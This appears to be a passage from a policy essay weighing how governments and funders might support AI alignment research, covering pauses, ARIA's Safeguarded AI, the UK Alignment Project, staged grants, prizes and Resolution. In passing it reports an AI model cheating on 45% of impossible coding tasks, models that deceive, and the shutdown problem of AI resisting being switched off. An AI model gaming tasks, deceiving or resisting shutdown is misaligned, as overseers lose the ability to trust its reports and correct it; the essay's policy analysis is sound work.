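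If a program rewards work that its reviewers approve of, the mistakes that survive will tend to be the ones reviewers are worst at catching. A big program also produces more evidence than anyone can check for shared errors. AI agents make mistakes that a person probably wouldn't. For example, an agent might give a file a name that reveals to the model being tested that the test is for scheming.

The paper lists steering a body of research among the tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, and steering research is the main job of a program's office. The office would also be under political pressure to report success. The American heart institute called a calf's eight hours on a plutonium-powered pump "substantial progress". A government that had spent billions on alignment would be just as keen to claim progress, and AI companies would be glad to quote the claim. A separate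 body could judge whether systems are safe, so that the office does not evaluate its own work, but this would not help if both relied on the same mistaken assumption.

A program could also shorten the time available by advancing AI capabilities. The Safeguarded AI program at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is building open-source tools for writing and checking mathematical proofs about software and machines. David Dalrymple, who then directed the program, says in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI companies can use the tools to improve their models' formal reasoning. A proof has to hold in every case, so a model trained with a proof checker has fewer ways to earn a reward by cheating.

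Dalrymple thinks this benefits both sides, since better models will also make the tools more useful. He may be right about protecting power grids and water systems from hackers. But a training signal that is hard to cheat is also very valuable to a company that wants more capable models.

### Buying time with a pause

A government could also try to change the arrival date, taken as given so far. In the illustration, a pause that cut the yearly risk from 50% to 10% would turn a good case for starting now into a good case for preparing first. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, or at least a much slower pace, followed by an international agreement.

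In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence issued safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it. Congress has not passed the bill.

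A pause has a large advantage over a mission program because people can stop building a system without knowing how to align it. But officials would still have to recognize which systems to stop. The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, including the capacity to deceive people or to modify their own functions. Researchers already measure deception in today's models, so a literal reading might cover products already in use. The pause would end once the department had written its rules, which could be long before anyone knew how to supervise superhuman systems.

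Some people in the technology industry object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, because developers elsewhere could continue. The bill would have the new department seek such agreements, but President Trump opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Lifland and colleagues give a partial answer to the objection. They think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher if an American company developed one soon, so racing ahead might not preserve much of a lead.

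A pause and a research program can also support each other. A pause provides time, but somebody has to use that time to learn how to make the next systems safe. If a pause proves politically impossible, research is still worth funding, although politicians could then cite an expensive program as a reason not to slow down.

### Whether to wait for better AI researchers

AI agents can now do some alignment research, which could be a reason to start or to wait. It favors starting because a government can buy computing power much faster than it can train people. Resolution, a nonprofit founded in June 2026 to combine alignment theory with automation, argues that the technology has only just become good enough. Coding agents improved quickly from late 2025 and can now run experiments, and AI models have begun to solve open problems in mathematics.

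Waiting makes sense because next year's agents will probably do more for the same money. ARIA, for example, had planned to spend £18 million on a team, chosen by competition, that would develop the machine-learning capabilities its safety system needed. By November 2025 it expected AI companies to produce many of these capabilities soon anyway, so it canceled the competition. If it had committed the money a year earlier, it would have paid for capabilities that were about to appear in ordinary models.

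More agents would mainly speed up work whose results can already be scored, and even the gains from that work may not last. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen and colleagues did not test whether their repairs would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

For the problems without a score, Resolution itself is not confident that automation will work in time. Agents can prove clearly stated theorems but are still worse than the best researchers at deciding which theorems are worth proving. They also cheat. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that were impossible to do honestly. Later agents may have better judgment, but an agent good enough to solve the hardest alignment problems might itself be a system that people don't know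 how to supervise.

A government can buy computing power quickly, so it can leave the largest purchases until late. Trained reviewers, secure facilities, good tests and agreements with companies take longer to put in place. The prospect of AI systems that are better at research is therefore a reason to start early on these and anything else needed to direct and check those systems.

### Funding many approaches at once

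Britain's Alignment Project is the clearest example of a government paying for many approaches to alignment. The AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with just over £15 million, which was a lot for the field at the time. The largest philanthropic funder had supported about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

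The fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026, when it named its first recipients. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* says the fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then had expert reviewers and a moderation board choose 60. The average grant is about £450,000, and recipients can also get computing credits and advice from the institute's researchers.

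The projects start from very different ideas about the problem:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in ordinary language that people can follow.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives to the rules under which AI systems operate.
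- The physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a way to train models that should make the result easier to predict.

Having sixty separate teams and outside reviewers makes it less likely that a few officials will put most of the money into their own theory, as happened in the cancer virus program, or drop cheap alternatives to the leading design, as happened in fusion.

This approach does not settle which projects a sponsor should expand. Parallel funding worked for the atomic bomb and the COVID-19 vaccines partly because tests showed which method was ahead. On the hardest alignment problems, a sponsor may still have 60 plausible projects after several years. The projects could also all fail for the same reason, or produce unrelated results that nobody can combine, a common complaint about the Human Brain Project.

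AI companies have some influence over the fund too. The fund's backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, along with several philanthropies and British, Canadian and Australian government bodies, according to the AI Security Institute. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* quotes Mia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, as saying that the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". The institute's review process gives the companies less control than Kraprayoon's consortium would, but a fund that depends on them may be reluctant to support research that could embarrass them.

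It is too early to judge the research, since the first teams have had their grants for less than a year, but the fund has already lost momentum. The AI Security Institute had planned to take applications for a second round in the summer of 2026, but the institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and a similar program is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for the institute's testing, research and technical standards, without setting aside a share for alignment. If the gap between rounds is long, some recipients may return to their old subjects, as many American scientists did when their targeted NIH grants ended.

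### Releasing money in stages

In a staged program, the sponsor sets conditions in advance and releases the larger sums only when early results meet them. The Human Genome Project worked this way when it paid for trials at six centers before expanding. The cancer virus program, by contrast, renewed contracts almost automatically.

Staging can also make a program easier to stop. If the heart institute had promised only a first stage in 1988, the contractors for the total artificial heart would have had less reason to feel cheated when it canceled their work, and fewer of their employees would have depended on the money.

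ARIA's canceled competition is a good example of how to proceed in stages. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency first paid up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals for the £18 million award. Shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of them. One asked why they didn't stop then, and the agency's chief executive agreed. Canceling was cheap because ARIA had not yet hired a winner.

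The same freedom led the program away from its original goal. Safeguarded AI was meant to show that powerful AI could work behind a "gatekeeper". The developers would describe the relevant part of the world mathematically and specify which outcomes were safe. The AI would then have to prove that its actions met the specification, and a simple program would check the proof. ARIA hoped this demonstration would persuade governments and companies to allow powerful AI only under such a system.

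Nora Ammann, the program's current director, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that by May 2026 timely international agreement on this looked less likely. The program moved the £18 million to its proof tools and now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. In the current round, teams build secure software in eight-week cycles while another group tries to break into it.

That gives ARIA a clear way to judge success, and the work may well be a better use of £59 million than the original plan. But verifying software does not align the AI that wrote it. A research program that can change course easily may keep shifting towards work with measurable results and leave the harder problem of alignment to others.

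Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a much larger staged award. The nonprofit received a base of $108 million, and another $52 million depends on how well it recruits and how much computing power it needs. These conditions track whether the organization is growing, but not whether its ideas are working. This is understandable, because there is no accepted measure of progress on the problems Resolution studies. Staging would therefore protect against funding an organization that fails to grow more reliably than against funding a theory that fails.

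DARPA has tried a staged approach on a tiny scale. Under a basic-research project called AICRAFT, AE Studio planned to give six researchers an engineering team for two weeks each to test risky ideas that might not find support elsewhere. Each researcher would spend about four hours on the project and receive $1,000, and the most promising idea might get another three months. AE Studio, which has long argued for this kind of public funding, also selects the researchers from the applicants.

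This is a cheap way to find out that an idea doesn't work, and it would have suited the early fusion devices that lost their funding. But it favors ideas that can show results in two weeks, which a theory of when human supervision fails probably could not.

### Sharing computers and access to models

Central planners in the cancer virus program did their best work when they supplied other laboratories. An alignment office could likewise supply computing power, datasets and access to the most capable models, and let scientists choose their own questions.

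This is becoming more important because companies now hold back some of their best models. According to Resolution, outside researchers will need strong security before a company will let them study such models, and sometimes the company may not be free to share them at all. A five-person university group could hardly afford to protect a model from foreign intelligence services. A government could build one secure facility for many groups to use, which was among the more useful parts of Hammond's 2023 proposal.

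But the government would have to get access to the models first. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share them. It relies on their goodwill, and its early access has been under threat. A law could require access, but a government can enforce such a law much more easily against companies based in its own country.

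Shared equipment doesn't ensure that researchers choose good questions either. They could use it to run thousands of experiments that all depend on the same doubtful measure. The facility might even encourage this if it came with standard benchmarks that made one kind of experiment much easier than the rest.

### Prizes for well-defined problems

A prize makes the sponsor define success in advance. Nobody had done that when three teams announced in 1971 that they had found human cancer viruses. A prize also lets people with unusual ideas compete without first convincing a grant panel.

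Philanthropists have tried a small version for alignment. According to Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment Awards*, Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to support a contest on the shutdown problem, the concern that an AI system might resist being switched off. Contestants submitted ideas for designing or training systems that wouldn't resist, so the judges had to assess how promising each idea was, much as they would when reviewing a grant application.

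A prize for proving a stated theorem, or for finding a goal that the organizers had hidden in a model, would be easier to judge. AI agents are also good at problems with a clear answer, so such prizes could attract a lot of work quickly. But it is difficult to choose a theorem that matters for real AI systems. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and someone has to fund that work before a sponsor can announce the prize.

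A prize with a badly chosen target can also reward a useless result, as one for meeting the artificial heart's 1970 goal might have done. Because a prize pays only at the end, it suits people who can already afford to do the research. The $1 billion prize proposed in Salon for a complete solution to alignment would face all of these problems.

### Protecting money for theory

A sponsor can also reserve part of the budget for basic questions and forbid managers from moving that money to projects with faster results. The artificial heart program needed a rule like this, because it ended cheap studies of physiology while renewing expensive contracts.

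In ARIA's theory strand, many teams work in parallel on ways to describe complicated systems mathematically. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active work at Oxford on certifying AI agents. Several other projects have closed, including Vanessa Kosoy's on the learning theory of AI safety. The whole program ends in late 2027, which leaves little time to develop a new theory.

Resolution's July 2026 award from Coefficient Giving is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project's entire fund, and it was approved only six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving's chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

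Resolution wants reasons to expect a system that behaves well in tests to behave well when nobody can easily check it. One line of research studies how neural networks learn, so that developers can see which stages of training most influence a model's behavior. Another looks for training methods that provably keep the risk of harm low under stated assumptions. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other to help a less capable judge find the truth. The founders hope to combine the two lines of research, because knowing when to intervene in training is of little use without knowing what to reward.

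Several research directors will run their own teams, with considerable freedom over hiring and methods. AI agents will do much of the routine work. Resolution thinks theory makes using agents safer, because researchers can check an agent's idea with both a proof and an experiment, and a false result is less likely to pass both.

The founders say they don't consider any single approach highly likely to succeed, and they acknowledge that their proofs will rest on simplified assumptions that real AI systems may not satisfy. Protected funding gives researchers time to find a good theory, but it can also support a poor one for years.

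Money for theory also cannot create experienced theorists. Resolution admits that it may worsen the shortage of them, because it will compete for the same senior people and does not plan to hire beginners who need a lot of supervision. It has already drawn people from the public program. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, was the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, and other founders came from the team that ran the Alignment Project.
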